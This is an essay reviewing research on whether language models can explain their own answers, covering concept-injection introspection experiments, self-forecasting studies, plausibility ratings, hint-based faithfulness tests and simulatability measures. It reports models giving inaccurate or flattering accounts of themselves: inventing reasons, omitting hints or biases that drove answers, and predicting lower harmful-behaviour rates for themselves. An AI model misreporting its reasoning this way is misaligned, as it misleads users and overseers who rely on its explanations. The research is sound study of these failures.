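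Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking someone to explain an answer. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its response. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the response, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting the concept after the response had no such effect, so the model's later answer must have drawn on the earlier activations. This is direct evidence against Sarkar's third step. However, when the model accepted the word, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

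In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested the stored states more directly. They injected a concept into an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only while the software built the cache for the first part of a conversation. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The text of the first part was the same with or without the injection, so any sign of the concept had to come from the cache. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could read its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

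The researchers also decoded the activations at intermediate layers and found strong evidence of the injection around layer 60 of 64, but it faded in the last few layers, before it could affect the output. So a model may carry information about its own state and still output a denial. The document's effect varied a great deal between models, though, and in Llama-3.3-70B it lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. If a few paragraphs of background can change a self-report that much, a user who asks "why?" has little idea how much of the available information the reply will reflect.

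### Detecting that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete things. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could recover most of nine concepts from their model's activations, but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald argue that recovering a concept this way shows only that an injection still has effects, not that the model has recognised it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

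Singh and colleagues asked whether the models were detecting interventions on their internal states. In Lindsey's test, every injection also made the model's internal state unusual, so a model that responded to anything unusual would do just as well. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called gaslighting, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with some concept but the researchers didn't alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these prompts as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated text from injections.

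The models' reports are probably partly right, because a prompt about an obsession probably does make a concept unusually prominent in the activations. A model that reported something unusual would be wrong only about where it came from. But the heart patient wants to know the source. If a model can detect that something pushed it towards "yes" but can't tell whether it was his age or the wording of the question, it can't explain its answer to him.

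Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which researchers had derived labels from a model's activations and asked the model to predict them. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model read short sentences about behaviour, such as a parent telling a crying baby that she loved or hated her, and predicted how its own activations would divide them into two groups. The model did well, but simple classifiers did at least as well using only the vectors for the words in each sentence before any layer had processed them, so the model may not have been reading its own state. When Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

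They found the same weakness in a test of how strongly a model held to a fact when its prompt contradicted it. For example, the model might have learned that Paris is the capital of France but be given evidence for Rome. A classifier that received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted which of three labels described the strength of the model's belief. It was right 50 per cent of the time for one model and 57 per cent for another, while the models themselves scored 46 and 48 per cent. The models may have had privileged access to their beliefs, but they didn't need it to get the scores they did in these tests.

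The classifiers don't count against Lindsey's experiments, because the injected content was not in the input. Gaslighting doesn't explain the "bread" experiment either, because Lindsey also injected unrelated words as a control, and the model's acceptance depended on whether the injected concept matched the word. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's models, since only Anthropic can alter their activations. They conclude that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense, not that models are incapable of it.

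### Training a model to report on itself

If untrained self-reports are unreliable, training may improve them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis: a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They set three tasks:

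- saying what kinds of text activate a given pattern inside the model;
- predicting what happens when a researcher replaces some activations, for instance putting activations from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris;
- predicting how an answer would change without a hint in the question.

The hint task is the closest to the heart patient's question. The researchers added lines such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, so that about half of the hints changed the answer given by Qwen3-8B, the model they were studying. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and, separately, a different model of the same size to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what.

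| Predictions exactly right (per cent) | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Without special training, the model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, so its account of what a hint did to its answers was nearly worthless. With training, its account became good, and better than that of a model with the same training but different internals.

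However, the advantage may come from the explainer being similar to the target model rather than from being the same model. In the first task, a slightly older version of the target explained it about as well as the target's own copy did, while a much larger model from the same family often did worse. The copy also differs slightly from the target because training changes it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

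A model could also succeed at the hint task by working out what it would answer without the hint, instead of inspecting how it used the hint. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier study, *Looking Inward*, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models could, though only on simple tasks. Simulating its own answer this way would give a model privileged access without any second-order representation. The patient could still use the result, because if the model correctly predicts that it would have said no to a younger man, he learns that his age made a difference.

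Another problem is that training a model to describe its behaviour may change that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compared trained models' explanations with their behaviour before and after training, and found that the explanations tracked the new behaviour, even though the training examples described the original model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their responses, and found that they also improved on questions with planted hints. It defines self-explanation as a model explaining its own behaviour, whether or not it does so by introspection.

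In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right. It means that Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong, but also that a user has no reason to assume any particular explanation draws on privileged access.

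### One answer and behaviour in general

People ask models about their general conduct as well as about single answers. A hospital choosing a model might ask how often it would drop a correct diagnosis if a patient objected. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' forecasts of their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They measured how often each of twelve models (some of them the same model with and without extra reasoning) showed the behaviour under different conditions. They then asked each model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

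| Information in the prompt | Question about the model itself | Question about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When the models had only a description, their forecasts of their own behavior were almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, whatever the subject. Seeing the exact items helped, but asking a model about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself. When Blandfort and Pawar averaged the other models' predictions about themselves, the average fitted the target model better (0.35) than the target's own predictions did. The models seem to predict their own behavior from a rough theory of how AI systems behave. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings were similarly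 relying on a general theory.

Asking models about themselves clearly made their forecasts more flattering. When they had only a description, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the evaluations where a high rate was harmful. A hospital would therefore do better to ask how often a capable AI agent would give in, and better still to measure the rate.

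The result is less damaging on the test of ability, where models found the same subjects hard, so there was little to know about any single model. On tests of whether agents followed policies, the models differed a lot and still showed no clear self-knowledge. Recent frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behavior, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

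None of this shows that a model can't explain one answer it has just given. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why this might differ from reporting a rate across many situations. The factors behind a single answer are present in the run that produces it, so training could teach a model to report them. A rate depends on how the model's weights respond to many inputs, so no single run contains it, and a model could state it only if it had learned it separately. Plunkett and colleagues' models may have learned something of this kind when they reported the weights behind their trained preferences.

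People can also know why they made one decision without knowing how they usually behave. A doctor may know quite well why she diagnosed a patient as she did but have no idea how often she gives in to patients who argue. So a model's poor forecast of its conduct is weak evidence against its explanation of a particular answer, and a good explanation of one answer is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

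### Whether to call it introspection

Philosophers disagree about what a system must do to introspect. One definition, by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, requires only that a system represent its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, apply a similar "lightweight" account to language models. They deny that a model introspects when it describes the process behind its own "creative" writing. They are more willing to call it introspection when a model estimates its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Barez and colleagues cite later work that weakens this example, which found that models were no better at estimating their own temperature than that of other models.

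In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova raises three objections to the lightweight account. The first is that introspection needs a subject who persists throughout, and a model has none. Different machines may even handle successive parts of a conversation. But answering the patient's question doesn't obviously require a persisting subject. The software can pass the stored states from one machine to another or recompute them, and an explanation can depend on them either way.

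Her second objection is that introspection can't be mistaken about whose state it is. Someone in pain can't be wrong about who is in pain, even if they misjudge the cause. A model's self-reports, she argues, rest on public text that would support the same claims about another system. Blandfort and Pawar's forecasts fit this description well. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" fits it less well, because the model's response depended on a state that the text didn't reveal. Yet that state led the model to mistake a word Lindsey had put there for its own. The people in Johansson and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake when they defended photographs they had rejected, so people may be immune to this kind of error about their present feelings but not about their past choices.

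Zakharova also objects that the lightweight account is too broad, because many systems monitor and regulate themselves but plainly don't introspect. That is a good reason not to infer a mind from a working self-report, but it gives the patient no reason to distrust the report, since he only needs it to depend on what determined the answer he got.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue instead that models may have genuine introspective abilities and may even be better at introspection than people. They reject several common objections, including that models deny having inner experience and that training on human feedback distorts their self-reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results support them on denials, since the model tested output "no" while its intermediate layers carried strong evidence of an injection. The objection about distortion is harder to dismiss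 because Blandfort and Pawar have since measured a flattering bias, though they did not establish that human feedback causes it.

The claim that models might outdo people at self-knowledge has little support so far. Cappelen and Dever argue that models' processing power and skill with patterns could give them better theories of mind than people have. But a better theory of minds in general would not give a model privileged access to its own, and it would help the model explain another system's answer about as much as its own. Lindsey's best model failed to report roughly four in five injected concepts, even under the best conditions.

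## Judging explanations by how convincing they are

A model's explanation sometimes draws on what determined its answer and sometimes doesn't, so anyone relying on these explanations needs a way to tell which ones do. The easiest way is to show them to people and ask whether they are convincing. Researchers call this quality plausibility, and define it either as how convincing an explanation is to its readers or as how closely it resembles one a person would give. The two usually go together, though an explanation that no doctor would have thought of might still convince a patient.

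### How researchers measure plausibility

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that most studies use one of two methods. In the first, people rate explanations on a scale. In the second, researchers score a model's explanation by how closely it matches one that a person wrote for the same answer. Both methods need a lot of human work, so researchers increasingly use a model as the rater. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several such systems, including one in which GPT-4 scores another model's outputs from 1 to 10.

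A bare rating doesn't show what the rater liked. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, borrowed a remedy from schools, where teachers mark essays against a rubric. Theirs sorts explanations into commentaries, justifications and arguments, and asks a series of yes-or-no questions about each. The evaluator first settles the task, the audience and the goal. Suppose a heart patient wants to understand a diagnosis, and the model outputs: "I said yes because he is over 40, and heart disease is much more common in men of that age than in younger men." The scoring would go roughly like this:

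1. Does it state an action and a reason? Yes, the answer and the patient's age. It is at least a commentary.
2. Is it grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent? Yes, so it is a good commentary.
3. Does it offer evidence? Yes, the claim about how common heart disease is. It is at least a justification.
4. Is the evidence plausible? Yes, so it is a good justification.
5. Does it contain emotional appeals or qualifiers, the marks of an attempt to persuade? No, so the scoring stops there.

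The explanation would get the same score if the flat ST segment had determined the answer and age had played no part. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues deliberately left fidelity to a model's inner workings out of their rubric because they wanted it to apply to any explanation, including those written by people. The rubric works well for judging the writing. They applied it to 26,000 explanations by people and six models, and found that the models' weak explanations mostly failed because they were long-winded, and rarely because of word choice or cohesion.

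### What a high score can establish

Plausibility is a reasonable test of an explanation of the world if the reader is competent to check it. A cardiologist who finds the sentence about men over 40 convincing has compared it with what she knows about heart disease, so her approval is evidence that it is true. Plausibility is a reasonable test of a justification for the same reason. At least two of Kunz and Kuhlmann's three raters found an explanation in 137 of GPT-4's outputs, and two raters never called the same explanation misleading. Their ratings are evidence about the facts and sums they could check.

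Ratings of how convincing the explanations were do not show what caused the outputs, because the raters had nothing to compare the explanations with. The raters also cannot assume that a false explanation would sound worse than a true one, because models learn from human text what a good explanation sounds like, and developers then train them further on people's preferences. These people see the text but not the model's activations, so they will reward a convincing false explanation as readily as a convincing true one.

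Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to difficult science and maths problems. The participants had finished high school, but most couldn't solve such problems themselves. One group also saw R1's own reasoning text. Another saw an explanation by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had only been asked afterwards to argue that R1's answer was correct. Participants said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0 per cent of V3's explanations and 56.5 per cent of R1's reasoning texts. Yet R1 could at least draw on its reasoning text when it answered, while V3 played no part in producing the answer.

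### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Readers can be too easily convinced, even of claims about the world. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) coined the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They told models to argue for the second-best answers to 500 commonsense questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's arguments raised the average convincingness of these answers from 2.96 to 3.53, while two other models' arguments raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. Before raters saw any explanation, the average for the same answers had varied from 2.96 to 3.74, a wider spread than any of these increases. Some of the "wrong" answers were also quite defensible, such as "trouble" for a question about what the government sometimes has too much of.

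The later studies are stronger. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of right and wrong answers to 100 commonsense questions. Each answer came with arguments by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both. An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 points out of 5 on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. This is a little worrying, because people are about as expert in common sense as in anything. Oddly, arguments for right answers lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that this follows from Grice's maxim of Quantity, since listeners start to wonder whether an answer is obvious if someone bothers to argue that it is plausible.

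When seventeen models rated the same material, arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings of those answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, roughly twice the effect on people. Models may therefore be easier to fool than the human raters they replace. Ajwani and colleagues had noticed a cruder problem in models from 2024, one of which gave every explanation in one test the same convincingness score.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

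| Average trust (out of 7) | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rested on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Trust rested on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When people went by the explanation, which they did about two-thirds of the time, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. People presumably chose "prior knowledge" when they had some, so the comparison partly reflects which questions they found easy and doesn't establish that readers should rely on what they know instead. The categories also depend on people's reports of what influenced them, and Nisbett and Wilson's findings about shoppers are a reason to be careful with such reports.

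In each of these three studies, the researchers chose the answer and asked a model to argue for it. The results show that a model can easily produce a convincing case for a wrong answer, but not how often its explanations of its own answers mislead people. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the studies as evidence that self-explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

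Palod and colleagues come closer, since R1 actually gave the wrong answers they used. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4 per cent of the right ones and 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With V3's one-sided explanations, the figures were 74.0 and 58.0 per cent. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which seems too harsh, because acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the rise from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent could easily be due to chance. Still, people who saw these explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants did better when the explanation argued both for and against the answer, accepting 67.7 per cent of right answers and 46.9 per cent of wrong ones.

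Readers can be overconfident about what a model will do, as well as about facts about the world. When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

### A convincing confession

An explanation that admits a fault is especially persuasive, since people rarely accuse themselves of stereotyping without cause. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models attributed it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led it to its guesses, right or wrong.

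DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used the word "stereotype" or a variant of it, and 108 began by thanking the user. Yet when the six models saw the texts without any background, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate, at 23 per cent (guessing would give 33), and the most confident, at 88 per cent. Claude Fable 5 got 94 per cent right, with an average confidence of 67 per cent.

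Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. The results don't quite show that, because DeepSeek V4 may well have been stereotyping. If so, its explanations were right to say it was, and the model that stereotypes most would be expected to report it most often. A comparison with GPT-4o gives better evidence for Lee's conclusion. GPT-4o attributed the teenager's text to an adult nearly as often (81 per cent of the time, against 90 for DeepSeek V4), but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. Since the two models made much the same mistake and explained it so differently, the explanations probably depend a good deal on how each model tends to word things.

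Lee never altered the three texts to find out which features had driven the guesses, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations was correct. Lee also didn't give the models a second attempt in the same session, which might have shown whether naming the fault helped them correct it. The study counted forms of the word "stereotype", so some mentions may not be confessions. It used three texts on one topic and had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

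### Explanations that only a measurement can check

A competent reader can check many claims about the world from knowledge alone, but not all of them. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 tune a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, and the training of a small image-recognition network. The model explained each change it chose. Chacón Sartori calls an explanation grounded if the measurements changed as it predicted, which is narrower than philosophers' use of the word.

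| Per cent | Changes that worked | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72 | 41 |
| Network training | 60 | 90 |

In one compiler test, the model explained that its change would reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got faster by at most 1.3 per cent, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 per cent. An engineer would have found the explanation sensible, and the speed-up would have seemed to confirm it. In the network, by contrast, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but its remedy made the results worse.

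Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to how much the model could observe. Training a network yields direct measurements of what is going wrong, while a processor's counters give only indirect evidence. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of changes available (12 and 24). A measurement can change for a reason other than the stated one, and the counters may not reflect a correct explanation, so 41 per cent is not exactly the share of true explanations. Chacón Sartori also assumed that every explanation was coherent, because the output format required a chain of reasoning, and did not measure coherence.

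### Whose judgement, and compared with what

Herrewijnen and colleagues criticize many current plausibility tests for ignoring the rater's expertise. A patient may be convinced by an explanation full of cardiological terms when a doctor would spot a flaw in the reasoning. They recommend recording who the raters are and taking this into account when judging the scores. They would have experts assess quality within the task and lay people assess more general qualities.

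Comparing a model's explanation with a single human one also ignores how much good human explanations vary. People who label hate speech, for instance, may disagree about both the label and the reason because their backgrounds differ. If the only reference explanation cites a patient's age, an equally good explanation that cites his heart trace will score badly. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that researchers accept several valid explanations, fit the measure to the task and check it with experts in the field.

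Both remedies would make plausibility a better measure of an explanation's medical quality, but neither would show whether age had affected the model's output.

### What each kind of evidence earns

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) sets out a ladder of claims that helps distinguish these things. It concerns models' accounts of human decisions, such as why a cardiologist sends only some patients for a scan.

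| Claim about the model | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the decision | It matches choices it has not seen before | Why she made those choices |
| It offers a rationale | Readers or experts find its account plausible | Whether the account reflects the source of her decision |
| It explains the decision | Tests tie the account to a specified factor and rule out weaker alternatives | Whether the account holds for other tasks and people |

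Wang worries most that the lower claims together can look like the highest. A system could predict the cardiologist's choice from a correlation and then attach a persuasive story, which would make it accurate and plausible without explaining anything. Wang therefore asks researchers to say exactly what an account is supposed to be right about, and to check that someone who made up a story knowing only the decision couldn't pass the same test.

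The same check makes sense for a model's explanations of its own answers, though Wang doesn't propose using it for them. Plausibility ratings fail the check. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V3 was such a storyteller, and readers preferred its explanations to R1's own reasoning. A test that V3 couldn't pass by writing well would have to involve the model that gave the answer, for example by rerunning that model with a different age.

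## Judging explanations by whether they predict the model's behaviour

Rerunning a model with a different age checks its explanation against what the model does, regardless of how well the explanation reads. This tests the explanation's faithfulness, or accuracy about what determined the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused faithfulness with plausibility. They imagined a judge who is given a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. They thought a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could get.

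Nobody can measure faithfulness just by reading explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to rate them wouldn't need them. Comparing explanations with correct answers doesn't help either, because something also determined the model's wrong answers, and a faithful explanation would have to identify it. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by assuming that a model's reasoning shows up in its behaviour in some particular way. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests of their day:

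1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The last of these assumptions lets a researcher delete "flat ST segment" from a patient's description and treat any change in the answer as the effect of that phrase. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumptions, and none is strictly true. For example, two doctors can agree on every patient and still reason differently. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong about some inputs, and that repeatedly showing this achieves little. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models and inputs.

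### Planting a hint

One way to find out whether an explanation leaves out a cause is to plant the cause. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2023. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours some other option.
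3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option.
4. Have another model check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, count the text as unfaithful.

The researcher knows that the hint changed the answer, so an explanation that never mentions it omits a decisive factor. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise the hint as an influence, so nobody should then expect the explanation to mention it. That may account for the omission, but the explanation is still wrong about what determined the answer. A more serious limit is that the test covers only the planted cause, so an explanation that mentions the hint could be wrong about everything else.

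By 2025 researchers were using hint tests on reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often such models acknowledged different kinds of hint. The rates were lowest for the two kinds that applied social pressure (35.5 and 53.9 per cent) and highest for the two that involved breaking rules (77.7 and 79.4 per cent). The rates also depended heavily on the method of checking. For hints that invited the model to flatter the user, the rate was 53.9 per cent when a Claude Sonnet model checked the responses and 97.3 per cent when a separate automated pipeline did.

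The test also works only on models that follow the hint. In a summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore such hints, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call this the vanishing signal problem. Ignoring the hints improves a model's answers, but it may still give false explanations of everything else. Their claim that the method "no longer works" is too sweeping, though, because *Lie to Me* had more than 10,000 cases to score, from models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B.

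Results on questions with hints may also not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 points on general benchmark questions.

### Comparing the causes with the reasons given

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the original question that influenced a model's answer. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

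To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They asked the model every version 50 times and measured each concept's effect by how much changing it shifted the probabilities of the possible answers. They also counted how often the model's explanations cited each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between a concept's effect and how often it is cited, so the score is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers and leave out those that don't.

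| Faithfulness score | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score is based on 30 questions and is very uncertain (the 90 per cent interval for GPT-3.5 on social bias runs from 0.42 to 1.00), so the ranking is unreliable. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

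Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was no less ambiguous, but both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a trained caution about stereotypes, which the explanations left out. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations more often left out this kind of caution, while GPT-3.5's more often left out social bias. GPT-3.5 may therefore have had the more harmful fault, even though it had the best score.

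Because the method changes one concept at a time, it can miss the influence of concepts that overlap. If a patient's pulse and blood pressure both point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may not change the model's answer, and both will then look irrelevant. Edited questions can also describe impossible patients. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent cases.

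### Predicting the next patient

Mayne and colleagues avoided invented cases by using real records. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. This is a form of simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, here with the help of an explanation. For heart disease, the test goes like this:

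1. The model under test reads a patient's record, answers yes or no, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another real patient whose record differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first record, the answer and the second record. It predicts what the tested model will answer for the second patient.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
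5. The tested model answers for the second patient, which settles whether each prediction was right.

The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right about 70 of 100 patients without explanations and 80 with them. The gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the predictor did better without the explanations.

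Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the others covered employees who might resign, incomes, a bank's marketing, and dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The study used five predictors. Explanations improved predictions of every model's behaviour, with gains from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better.

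| Per cent | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. It ranged from about 5 to 15 per cent across models. The label "highly misleading" is slightly unfair, since the predictors may have been wrong about some of these cases even without the explanation.

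This test works well for one of the moral dilemmas, in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which killed the men again. A reader who believed its explanation would have expected it to go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

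The moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of any dataset, 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 per cent. An average over all seven datasets is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model's explanations on one subject.

Mayne and colleagues also checked which features had changed in the misleading cases. In the income predictions, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. They concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant features, and were not generally covering up bias. This may be consistent with the nursing and bake-sale cases, because Matton and colleagues drew their social-bias questions from a set designed to bring out stereotypes.

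The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly predicted a change in 35.4 per cent of cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18.2 per cent. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained less. Explanations removed about a quarter of their errors, compared with about a third for the others.

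### Whose explanation it is

A sensible remark about heart disease might help a predictor even if it has nothing to do with the model that gave the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3 (a gain of 35.0 per cent against 33.2) and largest for GPT-5 (35.9 against 31.7).

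Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is consistent, and it also appears in Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning text. In the same results, however, another model's explanation achieved between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not private to the model. They also allow that a model may have learned facts about itself in training rather than by introspecting when asked.

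The comparison might even make self-explanation look better than it is, because the replacement explanations came from models that happened to agree on one case. An outsider that had studied many of the tested model's answers might have explained them better. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. The outsider's predictions were as good as the model's own.

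### Less encouraging results

An earlier test of simulatability, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), found no benefit from explanations. It used yes-or-no questions on twelve subjects, including hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. It avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because a lecture on calculus could help someone predict a model's calculus answers without revealing anything about the model. GPT-4 predicted the probability that each of two small models would answer yes, after seeing ten similar questions with that model's answers, either with or without explanations.

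The score was the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better. For one model it was 0.10 whether or not GPT-4 saw the model's own explanations. For the other it was 0.08 without them and 0.10 with them. Three other kinds of explanation did no better on average.

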